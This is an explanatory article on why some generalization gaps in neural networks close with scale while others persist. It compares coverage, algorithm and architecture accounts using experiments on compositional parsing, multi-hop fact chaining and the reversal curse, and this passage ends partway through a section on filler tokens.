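# Why Some Generalization Gaps in Neural Networks Close with Scale and Others Persist

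## What is a generalization gap, and what changes when a model is scaled up?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training a network means showing it many examples and adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to the right answers. Generalization is success on inputs that were not in the training data. Modern networks usually do well on new inputs from the same source as the training data (in-distribution inputs), but they can do much worse on inputs that differ from the training data in some specified way (out-of-distribution inputs).

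A generalization gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on cases like its training data and its accuracy on cases that differ from them in a specified way. Suppose a model learns to follow two-part instructions such as "sort the list, then reverse it". On new lists, it gets 99% right for instruction pairs that appeared in training and 40% right for pairs held out of training, so the gap is 59 percentage points. Some gaps have shrunk as models and datasets grew, and others have not. Larger datasets may leave fewer test cases that are truly new, and larger models may learn more general procedures. Some limits may come from a network's design or training objective, regardless of its size.

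The size of a gap depends on the test as much as on the model. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a toy language of 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models, on these commands. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, their best all-round network got 99.7% of those right. When they held out every command that needed more than 22 actions, the same design got 13.8%. When training included "jump" only on its own and the test used it in longer commands such as "jump twice", it got 0.08%. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90%, apparently because the turning action also appeared in the answers to other commands.

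A test combination can also look new but compute the same function as one seen in training. For example, sorting a string of letters and then picking its most common letter gives the same result as picking the most common letter without sorting. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a test combination should count as unseen only if it produces an input-output mapping that no training combination produced. By that standard, some published successes are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem.

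### Four kinds of gap

The classic case is new combinations of known parts. For example, a model might see "A hedgehog ate the cake" in training, but never see "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, and then be tested on "The baby liked the hedgehog". In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained small networks to translate such sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences and 16–35% on sentences that required recombination. It also varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The strictest version of the test, systematic generalization, uses parts that never appeared in any combination during training, as with Lake and Baroni's "jump".

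Test inputs can also be longer than those seen in training. For example, a model trained to add 15-digit numbers might be tested on 20-digit numbers, which require the same method with more columns. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed this test. Training on 30 digits, though, was enough for some success at 60. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat generalization to longer inputs as separate from generalization to new samples from the same distribution. They find that, for transformers with fixed numerical precision, using longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more strings.

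A model can also answer separate questions about two facts correctly and still fail a question that chains them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with the usual name for this failure, the compositionality gap. For example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts, or hops: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer. To measure the gap fairly, an experimenter has to check that the model knows both facts, since otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that it lacked one or both.

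Models can also learn a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other. For example, a model may name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named correctly, it succeeded only 33% of the time. The reversed questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had just got right, so the true gap is nearer 67 points than 46.

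Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data, so the same researchers also trained an earlier model, GPT-3, on invented facts that always put the description before the name. It scored 96.7% on questions that kept this order and 0.1% on questions that reversed it. They called this failure the reversal curse. It disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so the problem is with facts that the model has to recall from its weights.

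### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In each layer, attention lets each position gather information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

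Attention is a weighted average. In the version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2024) sets out in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, position *t* receives, in simplified notation,

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here *v_j* is the information available at position *j*, and *q_t · k_j* measures how relevant that position is to position *t*. The *q* and *k* vectors each have *d* entries. The softmax turns the relevance scores into positive shares that add up to one. The sum stops at *t*, so no position can use later text.

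Training consists almost entirely of predicting the next token in a vast amount of text. The loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Facts end up in the weights rather than in a separate lookup table. They get there as a by-product of training, because a model that has learned "the performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon" predicts such sentences better.

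A forward pass is one run of the input through the model's layers, and it produces one token. To answer the "Imagine" question at once, a model must find Lennon and then Ono in a single pass. With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the performer is John Lennon. Those words become part of its input, so finding Ono is a one-hop question for later passes. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) uses "latent" for two-hop questions that a model must answer without writing the middle step. The paper's models generalized better when they could write that step. The gap on latent questions and the gap with chain of thought are therefore separate measurements, even when the questions are worded identically.

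### Three quantities that go by the name of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (*N*), the amount of training data in tokens (*D*), or the computation used in training (*C*). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates the three with the standard approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is measured in arithmetic operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

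Those are the figures for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind researchers introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to learn how best to use a fixed amount of computation. They found that the data should double whenever the parameters double, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the formula gives *C* ≈ 120*N*², so a developer with four times the computation should double both. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer following the rule would multiply both parameters and data by about 2.2 every year.

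Many developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Still, a new generation of models usually has both more parameters and more training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The parameter count is ambiguous here, since each model uses only some of its parameters on any one token (37 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 49 billion for the larger model). Between the two models, the developers also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the algorithm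 that adjusts the weights.

If the newer model had a smaller gap on chained facts, the comparison could not show whether the extra parameters, the extra text or the new design had shrunk it. A token count also doesn't show what the text contains. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the training sets of large language models are largely unknown, so a model may score well on a supposedly new combination only because that combination was in its training data.

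Two sizes of DeepSeek-V4 make a better comparison because their parameter counts differ more than fivefold, but they were trained on nearly the same amount of data. The smaller version has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. It has less factual knowledge, but DeepSeek-AI reports that it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to write longer chains of thought. This is only weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, because the smaller model made up some of the difference by using more computation to answer.

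Controlled experiments separate the effects of model size and data more clearly. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained standard transformers of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens from the same collection, and also trained the smallest on two trillion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, going from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy from 44.5% to 60.6%. Doubling the data for the smallest model raised it to only 45.5%. That model already had about 770 tokens per parameter and was well into diminishing returns, so the small gain doesn't show that data hardly matter.

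Allen-Zhu also tested two-hop questions with every fact in the prompt. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and then a question requires combining two of these facts. Guessing scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts. Commercial models are far larger, so this result does not settle what they can do. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, which helps explain why most evidence about much larger models comes from uncontrolled comparisons.

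Loss falls predictably as parameters and data grow, and developers plan training runs using these patterns, known as scaling laws. But Yang and colleagues stress that these laws don't predict generalization to longer inputs. A model can get better at predicting ordinary text while a particular generalization gap stays the same size.

### What a network can compute and what training finds

A task is within a network's expressivity if some setting of the weights solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Training may rarely find one even when it exists. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) cites an experiment by Liška and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks 50,000 times on a compositional task. The networks had almost perfect accuracy on the training data, but only about 2% of the runs scored above 80% on the generalization test.

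Added parameters can also go into depth or width. Depth is the number of layers, which determines how many steps can run in sequence in a single forward pass. Width is the size of the vectors and blocks inside each layer. Adding layers normally makes a model larger, so Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, separated depth from size by narrowing the feed-forward blocks as they added layers. This gave them three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, in which depth varied but the total stayed the same. Loss is a poor guide to which shape is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower 48-layer one.

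Computation can grow while parameters and data stay fixed if training repeats the same examples. This sometimes produces grokking, where a network fits its training set early but begins to generalize only much later. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports grokking in a small transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The model memorized its training facts after about a hundred passes through the data, but it took about ten thousand before it could chain facts that it had never seen in any chain. An experimenter who stopped at a thousand passes would have reported a gap that more training would have closed. An ordinary transformer in the same study never closed the gap, however long it trained.

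## What do the three explanations claim, and where do their predictions part?

According to the coverage account, gaps close because datasets get larger. According to the algorithm account, they close because larger models use more general procedures. According to the architecture account, gaps persist because a network's design may rule out the needed computation, or its training objective may never reward it. Most researchers who argue for one of these explanations grant the others some role, so the strong versions below are more one-sided than the views most of them hold.

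### The coverage account

"The performer of 'Imagine'" and "the author of *In His Own Write*" both refer to John Lennon. Suppose that in the training text, the two phrases lead to the same answer whenever a question asks for a birthplace or birth year. A learner could then treat them as interchangeable. If it had seen the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", it could answer the same question about the author of *In His Own Write*. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) call this pattern matching and define coverage as the set of inputs that a chain of such swaps can reach from the training examples.

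Coverage in this sense is a property of the dataset, so a larger model trained on the same examples has the same coverage. More text helps only if it shows the parts in new shared contexts, and a single shared context is weak evidence that two parts always behave alike. Chang and colleagues don't claim that all generalization works this way. A model might also exploit a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or reuse one operation at several steps. The strongest version of the coverage account adds that these other mechanisms contribute little to the gains from scale.

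The argument for commercial models is cruder. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that training corpora have grown thousands of times larger since 2020. Unless filtering has kept pace, more corpora should contain semantic duplicates, training items that match a test question in content but not in wording. They hypothesize that rising scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect these duplicates. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies a similar idea to chain of thought, predicting that written reasoning should work only to the extent that the question resembles the training data in task, length and format.

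### The algorithm account

The boldest hypothesis, from the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, is that training amounts to a search for simple algorithms, built from parts, that explain the data. On this view, an algorithm differs from a table of stored answers because each part handles only a few inputs and the network reuses its parts for many purposes.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, explain why a general procedure should look better and better as tasks multiply. There are 8,008 ways to choose 6 modules from a set of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 from 32. A network that memorizes every combination separately would need about 113 times the capacity for the larger set. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such tasks, a plain feed-forward network can come within an error of *ε* using a number of neurons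 on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M,$$

where *M* is the number of modules. By this bound, doubling the modules at most roughly doubles the neurons.

The proof shows that such a network exists, but whether training is guaranteed to find it is an open question. A larger network has more room for a general procedure but also more room to memorize, so the account needs a further premise that training favours simple solutions when several fit the data. Redhardt and colleagues rely on this premise, as does the essay, though its author is not certain that simplicity is exactly what training favours.

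### The architecture account

On the "Imagine" question, an ordinary transformer identifies Lennon in its early layers and must then look up his spouse in later layers, which have separate weights. If the model stored the fact about his spouse only in early layers, the later layers can't use it. Kohli and colleagues argue that if a fact never appears in a chain during training, training doesn't lead the model to store a second copy in the later layers.

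*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the problem to what the upper layers learn. When the model trains on a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up that fact using the result of an earlier lookup. A larger network with the same design and training would have the same problem.

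Layer-local storage is only one candidate. A fixed number of layers also limits how many steps a transformer can perform in sequence, however wide it is. And on text where A comes before B, next-token prediction trains a model to produce B after A, but not A after B. This last limit comes from the training objective, so a different objective might remove it without changing the layers.

### What each account expects

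The table applies the strong versions to nine things that an experimenter could do. "No change" means no change in the gap.

| Intervention | Coverage account | Algorithm account | Architecture account | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add parameters, with data fixed | No change | Shrinks, if the data are varied enough | No change | Coverage and architecture |
| Add varied data, with parameters fixed | Shrinks as more test cases come within reach | Shrinks, perhaps suddenly, even for cases out of reach | No change, unless the new data reward the missing computation | Coverage and algorithm |
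| Add repetitive data | No change | No change, unless the extra training brings on grokking | No change | All three |
| Remove near-copies of the test | Widens, unless other examples still reach the test cases | No change | Widens, since the model could only have recalled its right answers | Coverage and architecture |
| Add layers at equal parameter count | No change | May shrink, if depth makes a procedure easier to learn | Shrinks, if the model lacked sequential steps | Algorithm and architecture |
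| Reuse layers | No change | May shrink with less data, but an ordinary model should get there too | Shrinks, even where ordinary models never improve | Algorithm and architecture |
| Change the direction of prediction | Shrinks, since the same text now supplies examples in the tested direction | No change, since a large model should already know how to reverse a fact | Shrinks, since training now rewards the tested direction | Coverage and architecture |
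| Put the facts in the prompt instead of the weights | Shrinks, if the training text has many similar prompts | No change, if one procedure serves both sources | Shrinks if storage was the obstacle, but not if depth was | Coverage and architecture |
| Inspect the network's internals | Shared representations only for parts seen in shared contexts | Reusable parts that also work on inputs out of reach | First step present, second step missing | Coverage and algorithm, on covered inputs |

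In every row, at least two accounts make the same prediction. This is unavoidable for most of these interventions, because the gap either moves in a given direction or doesn't, which leaves only two outcomes for three accounts to predict. Combining rows distinguishes all three accounts. If varied data help but extra parameters don't, that favours the coverage account. If both help, that favours the algorithm account, and if neither helps, that favours the architecture account.

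A series of experiments that changes only the data can still mix two rows of the table. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) describes a model that locates things in images. Its training collection grew from 0.26 million to 1.55 million samples over several releases, and each release added new kinds of task or image. The number of samples and their variety therefore rose together, and the paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate the two.

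Layer reuse can count against one version of the architecture account as well as for it. When every pass uses the same weights, all passes have access to the same stored facts, so layer-local storage can't explain any remaining gap. *DiscoLoop* (2026) provides a suitable test using two separate collections of 5,000 facts each. The model trains on all 10,000 single facts but on chained questions from only one collection, then has to answer chained questions from the other.

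Even with the facts in the prompt, a model might answer from memory or pick the only plausible answer there. *ImplicitHop* (2026) guards against both by giving the facts under invented names and surrounding them with 16 decoy chains that use the same relations. Its other conditions either leave the facts out of the prompt or give them under their real names.

Evidence from a network's internals is the hardest to interpret. If a researcher can recover the bridge entity from the network's activations, that is consistent with both the coverage and the algorithm accounts. The two accounts can be hard to separate anyway, because swapping interchangeable parts is itself a kind of procedure. A more informative test is whether the same internal part also performs its function on inputs outside coverage.

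Messy internals don't refute the algorithm account either. *Deep learning as program synthesis* compares a network to a microprocessor running Atari games. Someone who probed the chip's transistors one at a time would see a mess, although the chip is certainly running a program. The analogy is fair, but if a mess can't count against the account, most of the evidence for it has to come from behaviour.

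### Two faulty inferences

An architectural limit can make a gap persist through several generations of larger models, but so can other causes. The added training text may not cover the test cases, since rare combinations can stay rare in a bigger corpus. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links models' failure to chain facts to what their pretraining data contained. That is a coverage explanation for much the same failure that Kohli and colleagues attribute to the layers.

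The model may also have stored its facts in an unhelpful form. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) stores a new fact as an answer to output, while the second hop of a chained question needs it as an entity. If so, storing the fact differently could close the gap without changing the network's design.

Training can also miss a solution that the network is able to represent. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. Several correctly predict that transformers fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The reason they give is that transformers can't express the necessary counting for strings of every length. But small transformers fail to fit even their training examples when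 the strings are eight bits long. Only 256 such strings exist, so a lookup table would be enough. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is learning, so these theories are probably wrong about why transformers fail.

Better evidence for the architecture account would come from changing only the design, but even that may not settle the matter. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes sharing layers as one remedy for failed chains. It also proposes keeping the layers separate and training the upper ones further on single facts, in the form the lower layers pass up. If both remedies work, the standard design was capable of the task, and the failure came at least partly from the training signal.

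The opposite mistake is to assume that a model has learned a general procedure whenever a gap closes. One question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training document containing a function that does the same thing with different wording and code. A filter that looks for long stretches of text shared with the test can easily miss such a document. A model that learned from it might answer the question correctly without being able to solve an unfamiliar problem.

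Checking that a particular question had no such duplicate isn't enough, because gains can spread to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization." A developer who tests only on held-out questions from one benchmark would mistake it for broader generalization. Testing only on inputs of a fixed size can mislead in a similar way, because a large enough model can solve any task of a fixed size with a lookup table. Altabaa and colleagues therefore also test their models on inputs up to eight times longer than any in training.

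### How the accounts can combine

Wide coverage can be the very thing that leads a model to a general procedure. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from a common form of training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes wrong or low-confidence answers, and the second, called weight decay, penalizes large weights *θ*. The constant *α* sets the balance between them. If two mechanisms inside the network both fit the training data, one by memorizing and the other by a general procedure, training will tend to strengthen whichever produces confident answers with smaller weights.

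The memorizing mechanism has to change for nearly every new example, so the parameter norm it needs grows with the dataset. The general procedure already gives the right answer to a new example, so the norm it needs stays the same. As an invented example, if memorizing needs one unit of norm per example and the procedure needs 500 units in total, memorizing needs less norm below 500 examples and the procedure needs less above. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size. If the procedure is also slower to learn, grokking follows, because the network memorizes first and switches to the procedure later. Some tasks have so few possible inputs that even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size. Exact repeats shouldn't help a dataset reach that size, since they give the network nothing new to memorize.

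The kind of variety in the training data matters, as well as the number of examples. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse a one-layer transformer that must copy whatever followed the first appearance of a special token when that token appears again. The model could search for the first appearance wherever it occurs, or use a positional shortcut that fails when the spacing is unfamiliar. They prove that training produces the search when the distances between appearances are diverse enough, and the shortcut otherwise.

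Other work looks at task diversity, the number of different tasks in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models trained with moderate diversity that approach the general solution early and later shift toward memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that this shift never happens above a critical level of diversity.

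Redhardt and colleagues limit their own case for scale to training data in which every module appears and no group of modules is always separate from the rest. If modules 1–8 never appeared alongside modules 9–16, several rules for mixing the two groups would fit the training data equally well, and no amount of added capacity would identify the right one.

A network's design could affect the same comparison by changing how much capacity a procedure requires. A network that reuses its layers can use one lookup mechanism for both hops, where an ordinary transformer may need two. Reuse might therefore reduce the amount of varied data needed before chaining facts takes less capacity than memorizing the answers.

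If the causes interact in this way, an experiment that varies only one of them can mislead. Researchers who add parameters to a model trained on narrow data may see no effect and credit the coverage account, while those who use varied data may see the gap close and credit the algorithm account. To detect the interaction, they would need to train models of several sizes at each of several levels of data variety.

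## Which gaps have closed as models grew, and which remain?

Lake and Baroni, and later Kim and Linzen, trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks. By 2022, researchers could ask whether much larger networks had the same gaps after pretraining, the first phase of training, on a vast amount of general text.

### Semantic parsing, up to 540 billion parameters

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared two families of Google models, T5 (five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters) and PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query. The tests included COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. CFQ pairs questions with database queries, and the combinations in its test sets differ as much as possible from those in the training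 set. GeoQuery consists of geography questions that people wrote, and one version of it tests models on longer examples than those in training.

The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 62 billion parameters, adjusting all of the weights on the task's training examples. They also used in-context learning with all three sizes of PaLM, leaving the weights unchanged and putting worked examples in the prompt. A search program picked these examples for their similarity to the test sentence.

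Adding parameters mostly didn't help fine-tuned models. On the COGS sentences that require recombination, T5 scored 88.7% with 60 million parameters and 89.8% with 11 billion. On the longer GeoQuery examples, its score fell from 40.3% to 38.5%. The exception was CFQ, where PaLM's average over the three hardest test sets rose from 34% at 8 billion parameters to 53% at 62 billion.

The errors suggest why the curves were so flat. Asked what river flows through a place, the 11-billion-parameter T5 produced the query for a river located in that place. In the training data, "river" came before the "located in" symbol 51 times and before the "flows through" symbol only four times. On that version of GeoQuery, 72% of the model's errors similarly replaced the correct sequence of symbols with a more common one. According to the algorithm account, extra parameters help only when the data are varied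 enough, so this result, from 440 training examples, is weak evidence against it.

Scale appeared to help much more with in-context learning. PaLM's accuracy on new combinations rose with every increase in model size, but so did its accuracy on ordinary test cases. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on ordinary cases, then on the harder ones, with the gap in brackets. The CFQ figures are averages over the three hardest test sets.

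| Test | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new structures | 44.8% / 32.1% (12.7) | 63.2% / 44.8% (18.4) | 77.1% / 58.8% (18.3) |
| CFQ, new combinations | 15.3% / 1.0% (14.3) | 33.2% / 4.3% (28.9) | 55.0% / 8.4% (46.6) |
| GeoQuery, longer examples | 63.2% / 28.8% (34.4) | 81.4% / 40.6% (40.8) | 86.8% / 57.9% (28.9) |

PaLM got better at new combinations, but its gap widened on two of the three tests. Small differences may be noise because Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the CFQ gap more than tripled.

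In-context learning was usually weaker than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned 60-million-parameter T5 beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on COGS by 30 points. On longer GeoQuery examples, however, the largest PaLM scored 57.9%, compared with 44.2% for the best fine-tuned model. When the search program that chose the prompt examples had access to the correct answer, PaLM's COGS score rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, so some of the failure came from the prompt rather than the model's size.

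A third method, prompt tuning, freezes the model's weights and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. On one of the CFQ test sets, T5's score with prompt tuning rose from zero at 60 million parameters to 66.9% at 11 billion, while the 11-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% after fine-tuning. The large model could evidently do better than it did after fine-tuning, so the lower score reflects a failure of learnability. A flat fine-tuning curve therefore does not by itself show an architectural limit.

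By then, COGS no longer measured the same thing. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 16–35% on its new structures in 2020, while even the smallest pretrained T5 scored 88.7%. Size can't explain that difference. Pretraining probably explains much of it, though Qiu and colleagues had also simplified the formulas that the models had to write. Ordinary text uses "hedgehog" as the object of a verb many times, so pretraining supplies examples that the COGS training set leaves out. The same problem affects "jump" in Lake and Baroni's test. Both tests have also been public for years, so a high score from a current model would be much weaker evidence of generalization than the same score from a network trained from scratch.

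### Chained facts from LLaMA-2 to Gemini 3 Pro

Early evidence suggested that scale helped with only half of the problem of chaining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts of the form "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity linking the two facts.

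To test the first hop, the researchers replaced "Thriller" with "Superstition" in the prompt and checked whether the model's internal activations then pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 78% in the largest, where chance is 50%. For the second hop, they tested whether shifting the activations further towards Stevie Wonder would bring the model's answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, so the second hop did not improve with ten times the parameters.

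Results for some types of question differed a lot from the averages. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop figure was above 80% in all three models. Yang and colleagues also note that their method may understate what the models do, because it measures the effect of one layer at a time. They suggested that the second-hop figure might have stayed flat because of a basic limit of the architecture or of pretraining, which would fit the layer-local storage explanation.

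Later models did much better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested several generations of commercial models on two-, three- and four-hop questions that they had to answer immediately. A typical two-hop question was "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + atomic number of rubidium)?"

A model could answer an ordinary two-hop question without chaining facts, by recalling a sentence that contains the whole answer or by guessing a likely one. These questions are designed to make both hard. Atomic numbers and literature prizes are unrelated, so facts about them should rarely appear together in training text. Each template has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one scores below 5%. The questions also leave out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often beside Andrew Johnson's name that linking the two hardly counts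 as a hop. Missing facts explain little of the difficulty, at least for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right. It got 96.8% of the chained questions right when allowed to reason in writing.

| Model (year of release) | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

These are each model's best scores, which for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro came from prompts with filler text, and the filler had a large effect. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three, and if each added hop cut accuracy in the same proportion, it would score about 19% on four. The actual drop was sharper. A limit on how many steps a model can do in sequence could be the cause, although the four-hop questions also draw on a different mix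 of facts.

Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The requests went through an intermediary service, which might not have passed on all the reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. A limit of 20 tokens per reply left little room for hidden reasoning, and a model that was using it should have done better on four-hop questions.

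Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Progress hasn't been uniform, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the main questions than the older Opus 4.

Claude Opus 4.5 can also usually recall two facts at once. Asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, it was right 85.7% of the time when the prompt repeated the question five times. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. The extra lookup is trivial by itself but becomes hard when its input is a number the model has just computed and hasn't written down.

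Open models show a similar pattern. In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* reported that models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning off, correctly chained two real facts from memory 37–64% of the time. They chained four or more at most 12% of the time, even though each model was tested only on chains of facts it knew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has closed more of the gap. On hand-picked multi-hop questions that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered badly without written reasoning, Astra did well on some but still failed on others.

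None of these comparisons shows which kind of scale produced the improvement. Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, accuracy on two-hop questions about invented people whose facts never appeared in combination stayed at about 1% as models grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) also used invented facts. Such facts rule out memorized answers, but a model may not store them the way it stores facts from pretraining.

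### The same chains with the facts in the prompt

Models chain facts far better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of years and the physicists who won the Nobel Prize in each. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Using the tables is much simpler than recalling the facts, because the model only has to match a string in one table and look up the result in the next.

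The three families in *ImplicitHop* did almost as well with invented names, where memory could not help, scoring 100% on two hops and at least 94% on three. Longer chains remained hard. Kimi scored 99% on three hops, 81% on four, 58% on five and 29% on six. When the names were real and the models could use both the prompt and their memory, they scored 36–71% on six hops, compared with 4–29% using the prompt alone and 2–6% using memory alone.

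These results rule out the simplest version of the architecture account, in which a transformer can't use the result of one lookup in another within a single forward pass. They don't rule out layer-local storage, since attention can access facts in the prompt at every layer. They also don't show that a transformer has enough layers to do the same chain of lookups from memory, because finding a string in a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights.

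Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the information they need, as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models did on questions about birth years. Allen-Zhu tested those models straight after pretraining. The large open models that succeed differ from them in size, data and later training, so any of these could explain the success. Allen-Zhu recommends adding in-context reasoning examples to the training text early, because the skill is hard to add later.

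Even when all the information is in the prompt, the difficulty of a two-hop question also depends on its form. *ImplicitHop* gave 15 open models a random network of 50–60 nodes as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random pick would be right about one time in seven. The other twelve models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern. In a chain of facts, each step has one correct continuation, but a node in these networks has about three neighbours on average, so the model has to follow several branches and exclude any node directly connected to the start.

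### Filler tokens and whether depth was the limit

Filler tokens are text with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between a question and its answer. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% on the two-hop questions.

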